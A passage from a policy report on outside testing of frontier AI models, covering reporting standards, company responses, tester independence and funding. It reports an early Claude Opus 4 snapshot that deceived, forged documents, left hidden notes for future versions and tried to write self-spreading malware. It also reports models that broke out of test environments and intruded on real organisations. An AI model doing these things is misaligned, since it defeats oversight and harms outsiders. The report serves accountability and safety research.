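| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to; results that would confirm or rule out the danger; a sample question and answer | Poor: laboratory skill is a clue to the danger, but there is no threshold or sample |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; how the developers made and checked the marking scheme; who or what did the marking | Partial: 156 questions based on experts' protocols, but nothing on marking |
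| Elicitation | Exact model version; active safeguards; methods used to draw out the model's best performance | Missing |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Missing |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they were recruited; their scores; how they were encouraged to do their best | Partial: size, qualifications and one score |
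| Interpretation | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what would prove them wrong; forecasts; time allowed to study the results; disagreements | Missing |

The description includes four precise numbers and sounds thorough, but it omits GPT-5.5's score. A reader might also assume, without confirmation, that 36.4% is the danger threshold. The template would make omissions like these much easier to notice.

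The criterion about results that would confirm or rule out a danger is especially useful, because without it a company can explain away any score. In one biological exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model to write reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that repeating the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. STREAM does not strictly apply to this exercise, which was not a benchmark, but his question is the one the criterion covers.

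McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state which safeguards were active, because some companies have published results only for models with safeguards on. Undocumented changes to a test also make its results hard to interpret. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the ProtocolQA benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but scores on the two versions are not comparable, and outsiders need the details to understand the new score.

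STREAM has limits that its creators acknowledge. It grades the reporting and not the test, so a company can get full marks for a clear account of a bad benchmark. Its criteria also don't cover who ran the test, who paid, who could edit the text or what the company changed afterwards, which readers need to know to judge an outside test. *Audit Cards* comes closer on some of these points, since it covers the limits evaluators worked under and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. A company could use STREAM to report the results and add a short statement on the tester's terms, as METR does with its notes on independence.

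Companies may object to the extra work, because they write these reports on tight commercial schedules. McCaslin and colleagues think a common template would save time, since staff and outside testers would no longer have to decide from scratch what to include. This seems plausible for a company's second report using the template, but less so for its first.

### Whether detail helps attackers

A more serious objection is that attackers can use a good description of a weakness as instructions for exploiting it. Companies had already used this argument to limit what they published when Lee (2024) discussed it in *No Safety Without Standards*. The danger may remain after the weakness is fixed in one model if the same trick works on others. Even a report without instructions can draw attackers' attention to a promising method. A sample question from a weapons benchmark, which STREAM calls for,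 could do the same.

McCaslin and colleagues accept the objection and propose a way around it. The company would leave the sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then write a statement for the report. For instance, if a company can't safely publish a sample question, the institute could read the questions and confirm that they test what the company claims.

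This is a good answer as long as the third party is independent and has enough time to look, and the company is willing to share. The institute's statement should specify what it saw, what it checked and whether it disagreed with anything, because saying only that it "reviewed the materials" would be too vague to be useful. A government institute that a company leaves out of testing, as Anthropic reportedly did with the British one in September, would struggle to vouch for the details.

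Lee had wanted a stronger system, in which a central body would receive companies' red-teaming results and detailed logs of what they did to fix each problem. That body could compare companies, which an institute that vouches for a single report cannot do. But it would also hold a collection of weaknesses that attackers would want to steal.

The objection applies to only a small part of what companies leave out. An attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the tester, the number of days they had, whether the company paid them or who approved the final wording. The version number and the safeguards switched off for the test would help an attacker little more. Of the eight items on the list, only the method, the result and the fix are likely to contain dangerous details, and a company can usually describe even those in general terms. For example, it could tell the public a good deal about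 a test, and give an attacker almost nothing to work with, by reporting that two outside experts with a helpful-only model got past a biological safeguard in four days and could not do it again after a fix.

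## What companies do with the findings

A company can publish a full account of an outside test and still do nothing about the findings. According to *Audit Cards*, audits work only if the tests are rigorous and the results inform decisions. Outsiders can rarely check how a company uses the results, because it makes those decisions in private.

### Responses on the public record

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looks for public evidence of how companies responded to outside findings. Harvard's Belfer Center published it on November 18, 2026. The researchers collected 449 reports on leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, came from tests of an identifiable model or developer,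 and might be a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case of binding action.

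A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the tester, counts the same as one that did nothing, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of serious findings. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

The sample comes from published reports, so it misses whatever contracted testers told companies in private. Whether each response was proportionate is also a matter of judgment. Some companies may have had an innocent reason for not responding, such as having already replaced the model by the time an academic paper about it came out. The count could also be too high in places, because a company might credit a tester for a fix it was going to make anyway.

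But 14% is still low, and companies could raise it with little effort if they are fixing more than they report. One sentence in the next system card naming the finding and the change would usually be enough.

### OpenAI's answers to the gpt-oss reviewers

One of the best-documented responses is OpenAI's. Before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained dangerous copies of them, and METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an individual expert, reviewed its methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked highly urgent.

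Several changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR cared about this test because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA result could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed it as "High" capability, the level at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. After the review, OpenAI trained the dangerous copies further on correcting laboratory procedures. It also added a similar test built from material that was not online, so that a model could not have memorised the answers.

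OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. It didn't apply a stronger testing method to every test because it had already tried the method in places and expected little from full reruns. It kept ProtocolQA in its danger thresholds because no other test gave the same information. The third recommendation was to take refusals into account in a comparison with closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little. OpenAI gave no public reasons for declining the eight less urgent recommendations it didn't adopt, although METR reports that OpenAI told it the reasons for declining some of METR's.

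OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the table METR published that October adds up to eight (METR, 2025). They disagreed about at least one important recommendation, that OpenAI set clear criteria for classing a model as "High". OpenAI listed this as implemented, while METR considered it only partially addressed because OpenAI had described "a holistic process" without publishing the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without seeing the thresholds, outsiders can't be sure that the company didn't adjust them after seeing the results.

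The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out a recommendation to spend another three months working on the whole approach. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR originally compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how OpenAI had followed up on the request for criteria. OpenAI, which had to approve METR's account before publication, asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. But such a comparison is about the most direct evidence of influence readers could get.

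### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of its overseers. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future versions of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

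Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, which suggests it was not trying to bury the warning. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) soon brought it to a wider audience.

According to the card, Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and attributed it largely to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and most of Apollo's scenarios included a prompt to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic's staff then discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. They doubted that this was the sole cause, and made several changes to the training. They reported that the final model very rarely followed such instructions.

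Anthropic therefore released a different version from the one Apollo had warned about, but it had no results from Apollo for the final version. It relied on similar scenarios from its own automated tests, and believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it "a strange choice" to get such a warning and not hire Apollo again for the final model. The commenter praised the card overall, and thought companies that neither admit the risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

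Apollo later tested the released model, and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes two main settings. When the prompt gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered, the released model schemed about as often as the snapshot, with no statistically significant change. When the prompt gave a goal without that pressure, or in one task no goal at all, the released model schemed roughly half as often as the snapshot, but still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. So the new training helped most when nobody was pushing the model to misbehave, which is probably the more important setting for ordinary users. Anthropic's belief that the model was back in line with others looks somewhat optimistic.

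Apollo Research also questioned its own advice. It hadn't known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards the released model would have, and its scenarios were so artificial that it was hard to predict real use from them. It remained unsure whether the recommendation had been adequate or overly cautious. In hindsight, it would have advised Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from and do more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did much of this, but its own staff had also seen the problem, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo's warning contributed.

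### Flaws that OpenAI fixed after government tests

The British and American institutes have had clearer successes. Their work on OpenAI's products in 2025 led the company to fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day and to spend months changing its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes both in more detail.

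An attacker who exploited the two ChatGPT Agent flaws could have taken over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They discovered otherwise only after more work, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. A tester with only a few days might have reported both flaws as harmless.

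In the biological work, some of the British institute's reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many led to no change. It reports the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

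This evidence is stronger than Anthropic's for Opus 4 in one respect, because the people who found the weaknesses returned to attack the improved version. A company that checks its own repair may test only the attack it already knows about. But OpenAI wrote this account too, and it includes no before-and-after success rates, so readers can't measure the improvement.

### Fixes, safeguards and release decisions

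Companies can respond to findings in several ways. They can fix a specific flaw, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, which blocks one known attack. A more ambitious response is to improve a safeguard, such as a classifier, which should also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Companies can also delay, restrict or cancel a model's release, which can cost them far more than a week of engineering.

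| Case | What the company changed | Who checked the change | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | The tests behind its risk estimate, and the training of the dangerous copies | METR, from the published paper | METR did not assess whether to release |
| Claude Opus 4 | The model's training | Anthropic before release; Apollo afterwards | Anthropic released a later version; Apollo's part in that is unclear |
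| ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | OpenAI does not name anyone | None reported |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Monitoring, classifiers and product settings | The UK AI Security Institute, through repeated attacks | None reported |

None of these cases clearly shows an outsider changing a company's decision about a release. In its November 2025 article on external testing, OpenAI promised to outline how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions". It described experts whose views became part of the overall assessment and reviewers who improved a method, but gave no example of a release that it delayed or restricted because of outside assessments. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since a company might not want to advertise that it came close to releasing something dangerous.

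A company can fix every flaw it hears about and still release a model too early. If testers find a new jailbreak every day until the launch, the company is right to close each one the next morning, but that isn't enough, because the steady rate of discovery shows that many more probably remain.

### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tried to raise this larger kind of concern during the testing of GPT-4 in 2022. Labenz described the attempt in a thread on X in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. According to the thread, Labenz joined the red team, found GPT-4 astonishingly capable, and concluded that the testing was not good enough for such a powerful model. Many of the red teamers did little, and the early safeguards were easy to get around.

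Labenz asked a few people who knew the field for advice, then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but never used it. Meanwhile, another red teamer had told OpenAI's staff about a conversation with Labenz, and the staff removed Labenz from the programme for talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote that they had heard of Labenz's indiscretions and would pursue the matter internally.

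This is one person's account. OpenAI had a fair complaint, because Labenz had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. But its staff apparently addressed only that complaint, and not the separate question of whether the testing was adequate. OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 until its release, so it may have dealt with some of the concerns anyway, though Labenz was no longer in a position to find out.

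The episode is old, but it shows why it matters how a warning reaches the board. Directors who hear about a test only from the managers responsible for it will probably hear the managers' view of the tester as well.

### No duty to answer

A contract can require a tester to report every finding without requiring the company to act on any of them. None of the contract clauses OpenAI published in 2025 requires it to answer a finding, delay a release or inform its board. The full contracts may contain more, but OpenAI chose these excerpts to show testers' publication rights and what it expects of them, and including a promise to respond would have reflected well on the company. Unless the law requires more, a tester who reports a serious danger may get a prompt fix, an acknowledgement or no reply.

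Companies could be required to respond to findings without having to follow the tester's advice. Apollo doubted its own advice within months, and OpenAI had plausible reasons for rejecting some of the gpt-oss recommendations. A company could reasonably be required to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, giving its decision, the reasons and the name of the person who decided. If the company claimed to have fixed the problem, the tester could test it again. A warning against release could go to the board in the tester's own words. The gpt-oss review came fairly close to this for urgent recommendations, which suggests that the paperwork is manageable.

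Companies could reasonably object that weak or repetitive reports would use up staff time just before a launch, when they have least to spare. They might also avoid the duty by inviting fewer testers or asking narrower questions. The gpt-oss reviewers already had to stay within OpenAI's limits. This is a real drawback while outside testing remains voluntary, but limiting the duty to high-severity findings would reduce it. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, inspired by those industries, could make AI companies' responses more consistent.

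### Why published successes mislead

Most detailed accounts of outside testing end with a fix, partly because of which accounts get published. A company has more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix, and the tester often can't disclose the unfixed flaw without the company's permission. Even a well-meaning company and tester would wait to publish a flaw that attackers could use until it was fixed. Readers could therefore see a long series of successes whether companies fixed 90% of the flaws testers reported or 20%.

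The Belfer Center's figure is probably biased in the other direction, because it excludes unannounced fixes and everything that stayed private. The two kinds of evidence can't simply be averaged, because nobody knows how many findings are missing from either.

Outsiders most need totals that show how a company handled its findings. OpenAI's statement that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations is less impressive than a story about hackers and a one-day repair, but it is more informative because it also shows how many recommendations OpenAI did not act on. Without describing any attacks, a company could publish the same kind of figures for all its outside tests: how many serious findings it received, how many it fixed, how many it rejected, and how many were still open on release day.

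Even a complete count of the actions companies take after testing would not show which ones the testers prompted, because a company may have planned them all along. To find out, a company could record its intended release date and safeguards before reading the testers' report, and give a copy to someone independent. Anyone allowed to compare that record with the company's final decisions could see what changed after the report arrived and ask why.

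## Who pays and picks the tester

A tester who reports a serious flaw may also hope that the company will hire them again. That hope may influence the decisions testers often make on which competent people disagree, such as how long to keep trying for a higher score, or whether to call a result "concerning" or merely "notable". If each of those decisions slightly favors the company, the report will be too reassuring even though every sentence in it is true.

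### How dependence can bias an honest report

Suppose an evaluator and a company have agreed that a model counts as dangerous if it scores 60 or higher on a virology test. With one day of testing left, the best score is 57. The evaluator could report 57 or ask for three more days to improve the prompts. Both choices are defensible, so a little pressure may be enough to sway the evaluator.

Fees are the most obvious pressure. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company may hesitate to ask for time that could delay a launch. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. According to Koivula and Tlaie, research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings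 in management's favour even without outright fraud.

Companies can also pay in kind. Running a leading model through thousands of long tasks is expensive, so developers often give evaluators free tokens, the units used to measure and charge for text. An evaluator that also uses those tokens for its other research would have to find the money or drop some projects if the developer stopped supplying them.

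A company's choice of tester can bias the results even if every tester is honest. If ten competent evaluators studied the same model, seven might place it below the danger threshold and three above. A company that knows their earlier work can hire one of the seven and get a sincere, reassuring report. Evaluators who notice this then have a reason to become more lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors ended up relying on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages.

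The hope of future access influences even testers who take no money from a company, because donors can't replace access to its unreleased models the way they can replace a lost fee. METR says this hope made it slower to object to redactions in its May 2026 report.

Some evaluators may also own shares in the companies they test. Koivula and Tlaie expect this to be common because some of the people with the technical skills come from AI companies, whose employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An evaluator with a large holding could lose money by writing a damaging report.

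Staff who move between companies and evaluators create a similar problem. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year may call a finding "notable" rather than "concerning". But people who have worked at an AI company know how training runs go wrong and which internal records to ask for. A complete ban on these moves would shrink a field that already has few qualified people. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues favour would preserve more of that expertise.

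### OpenAI's offer and METR's refusal

OpenAI promises that an assessor's pay never depends on their findings, and it counts credits for its models as pay, just like cash. The promise rules out bonuses for favorable findings but doesn't remove other pressures, because OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI's definition of compensation includes these tokens, while METR discloses them but doesn't count them as funding. This difference matters when comparing evaluators, because two that both say they take no money may depend on companies to very different degrees.

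METR gets most of its money from donations. Its first large sum came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. With this many supporters, it could probably survive losing any one of them, unlike an evaluator that depends on a single large client.

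*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that such donations still don't make evaluators independent. The essay examines the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September open letter on embedded evaluators. Many of them belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have given heavily to AI safety. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among these companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI and at the grant-making charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluation group Guidelight. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

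Bak-Coleman uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest to criticize METR. In the test, staff write down the details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would consider that evaluator independent.

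The comparison raises a fair concern about public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main subject. It is weaker as evidence of bias, because the essay maps connections between people and organisations without identifying a report that those connections distorted. Unlike an oil company's shareholders, donors who fear an AI catastrophe may also be happy to fund research that reflects badly on AI companies, and METR has published plenty of it.

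A more serious worry is that donors influence which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator whose donors care most about catastrophe will probably study whether models can escape human control before it studies whether they screen job applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is open to "industry and ideological capture", and that current plans concentrate on catastrophic risks. No reader could detect this bias in a single report, because each report might be fair about the question it covers.

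### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with Accenture combines several of these ties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nine months earlier, the two companies had expanded their commercial partnership, announcing a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025).

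Accenture therefore sells services built on the product it will test. It is less vulnerable than a small nonprofit in one way, because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic's testing fees. It also has a reason to look for faults, because its own clients will suffer if Claude fails. But a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's. Arthur Andersen was in an uncomfortably similar position, because it also had a valuable consulting business to protect.

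Anthropic announced the deal on September 18. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter the same day. One of the letter's conditions is that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies that embed them, which Accenture could hardly meet. The signatories also wanted funding arranged so that evaluators could be confident of keeping their income after an unflattering report. The forum's AEF-1 standard, covered in a later section, also sets terms for independence.

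Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and according to Stanciuc it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed yet. This is unusually candid, but Anthropic is one of the few companies that could help create a pooled fund. More than a year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had published a plan for one. They proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, should start it, perhaps by expanding the existing AI Safety Fund.

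### Rivals as testers

AI companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models make up facts, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

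A rival AI company has expert staff and plenty of computing power, and it doesn't need fees from the company whose model it tests. But it could be too harsh, because it gains customers if the other company's model looks dangerous. When two companies test each other, both could also be too lenient, because each knows the other will report on its models. The 2025 results included praise and criticism in both directions, so crude hostility wasn't a problem, but readers can't tell from the reports whether the two companies went easy on each other.

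OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language summary of that article, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in 2026. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then collapsed.

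Even if the companies had signed the deal, it would not have covered unreleased models, so neither could have warned the other about a danger before launch or examined the models that the other's staff used internally. The limit is understandable, because few companies would want a competitor to study their next product. Rivals can therefore be useful extra testers of released models, but they are unlikely to replace evaluators who get access before release.

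### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have run a controlled experiment on who should choose and pay pollution auditors in the western Indian state of Gujarat, but no one has run one for AI evaluators. Certain industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company chooses and pays its evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

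The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had these features:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
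- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the re-checks earned more.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

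Better reports also led plants to pollute less. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but the comparison with AI has limits. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much central payment would have helped without re-checks. An AI industry fund that paid testers but never re-checked their work would copy only part of the reform that worked.

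Pollution is also easier to re-measure. A second technician can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Another team could repeat a benchmark of an AI model's virology knowledge if the company kept the same snapshot available. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers would be much harder to re-check, because experts don't agree on how to measure that likelihood.

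Random assignment also needs enough auditors. If only three organisations can run a certain test and two already have contracts with the company, a lottery won't achieve much. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke pollution limits, and even close them. An AI company that faces no penalty for a bad report may not act on it, even if random assignment makes the report more truthful.

The auditors in Gujarat also often recorded false numbers, which is worse than the honest bias described earlier. Their case shows that people who do the same job can report very differently depending on who picks them, who pays them and whether anyone checks. It is not evidence that AI evaluators falsify results at anything like the same rate.

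### Ways to pay for testing

The table compares five ways to fund testers. Here, a pooled fund is one that companies join voluntarily, while a levy is a payment that the law requires.

| Funding | Who selects the tester | Who can withhold money | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fee | The company | The company, by not renewing the contract | Companies can shop for a lenient tester, and testers have a reason to please them |
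| Donations | Donors choose whom to support; the company decides whom to admit | Donors | Money is unpredictable, donors' concerns influence what gets tested, and the company can refuse access |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Member companies, by leaving or paying less | Companies may quit after a bad report, and some may never join |
| Levy | An administrator set up by law | Legislators, by changing the law; a company that refuses to pay faces legal action | It needs legislation and new institutions, which companies may try to influence |
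| Public budget | A government body | Legislators and ministers | Taxpayers bear the cost, and testers are exposed to budget cuts and political pressure |

Having companies pay for testing isn't a problem in itself. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator can choose the reviewer. A government could adopt this arrangement for AI fairly quickly, since it wouldn't have to set up a fund first. Kalkar and colleagues note that someone would still have to define when a regulator could demand such a review.

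Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a voluntary fund. They calculated in 2025 that this came to between $10 million and $50 million for the top companies, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period, so that neither side became too comfortable with the other, and would have a protected way to report interference.

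The cost of a common fund looks manageable. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range. The partnership covers more than a share of the fund would, but a company that can spend that much could also afford the fund.

The harder problem is how to stop members from leaving when they dislike a report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, offers a partial answer. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that was meant to last six years, and it can't dismiss a board member unless separate trustees agree. The trust protects the board from a sudden loss of money, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to refill it. They see the same weakness in the International Accord, which charges clothing brands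 for factory safety programmes on a sliding scale but gets nothing from brands that never sign.

Government and industry can fund an institute jointly. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees its research and a second reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors. This arrangement reduces the influence of any single funder, though an institute could still struggle if both its government and its industry did not want a question studied.

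### How a levy could work

Kalkar and colleagues favour a levy. They designed it for independent verification organisations, bodies that governments would license to check AI systems and that a later section covers. They belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and might benefit from more money for it, but their plan is detailed enough to judge on its merits. It would work roughly as follows:

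1. A law requires AI companies to pay in advance, with larger fees for more complex assessments.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators help to govern it.
3. Evaluators bid for each assessment by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out unsuitable bids before it compares prices.
4. The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
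5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

The evaluator would also earn nothing extra for finding more failures. A bounty makes sense when a company wants people to look for a jailbreak, but it could encourage an evaluator hired to give a balanced assessment to exaggerate small problems.

The plan has two American precedents. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. They don't choose the reviewers, and the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. The other is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to supervise the auditors of public companies. Those companies must pay for the board.

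The second precedent only partly supports the plan, because the fees pay for supervising the auditors, while each public company still hires and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues are thus asking for a stricter separation in AI than American law requires in finance. The Gujarat results are a good argument for it, though a regulator might get some of the same benefit by inspecting company-paid evaluators often enough.

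Their plan also includes something like Gujarat's re-checks. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. But the administrator would release the money in response to documented risks or evidence, whereas the technicians in Gujarat returned to plants at random. Random checks deter better because an evaluator can't avoid them by writing a report that raises no suspicions. The fund could easily set aside some of the reserve to repeat a random sample of tests.

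The plan's biggest weakness is that much of it doesn't exist. Somebody would have to set up the fund administrator, the body that designates evaluators and the organisations that certify their staff, all while AI models keep changing. If the administrator knew less about AI than the companies, it might also come to rely on their advice, even if they had no vote.

A fund also cannot give an evaluator a model to test. A company that disliked its assigned evaluator could provide access late or withhold internal records, so the evaluator would again have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators take such disputes to an arbitration authority whose decisions are legally binding. Without a process like this, companies would still control what the evaluator sees, even after losing control of the payments.

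## Who answers when a test causes harm

A misleading test harms the people who rely on its results, but events in the summer of 2026 showed that tests can also harm people who have never heard of them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests that a contractor had helped set up. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models it was testing had targeted strangers on the internet.

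Anthropic's and AISI's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The testers had switched off the classifiers that would block hacking in a released product. Anthropic later found, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three intrusions it discovered. Testers who remove such safeguards also remove a protection for outsiders, so they have to compensate by isolating the test properly.

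### Who did what, and when

The table combines that assessment with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. Irregular is the security firm that also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. GitHub is a website where programmers share code.

| | Three incidents disclosed in July | Fourth incident | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one run |
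| Who ran the test | Anthropic | Anthropic | AISI |
| Who built the environment | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Who removed the safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers |
| When it happened | From April 2026 | January 2026 | July 25 to 28 |
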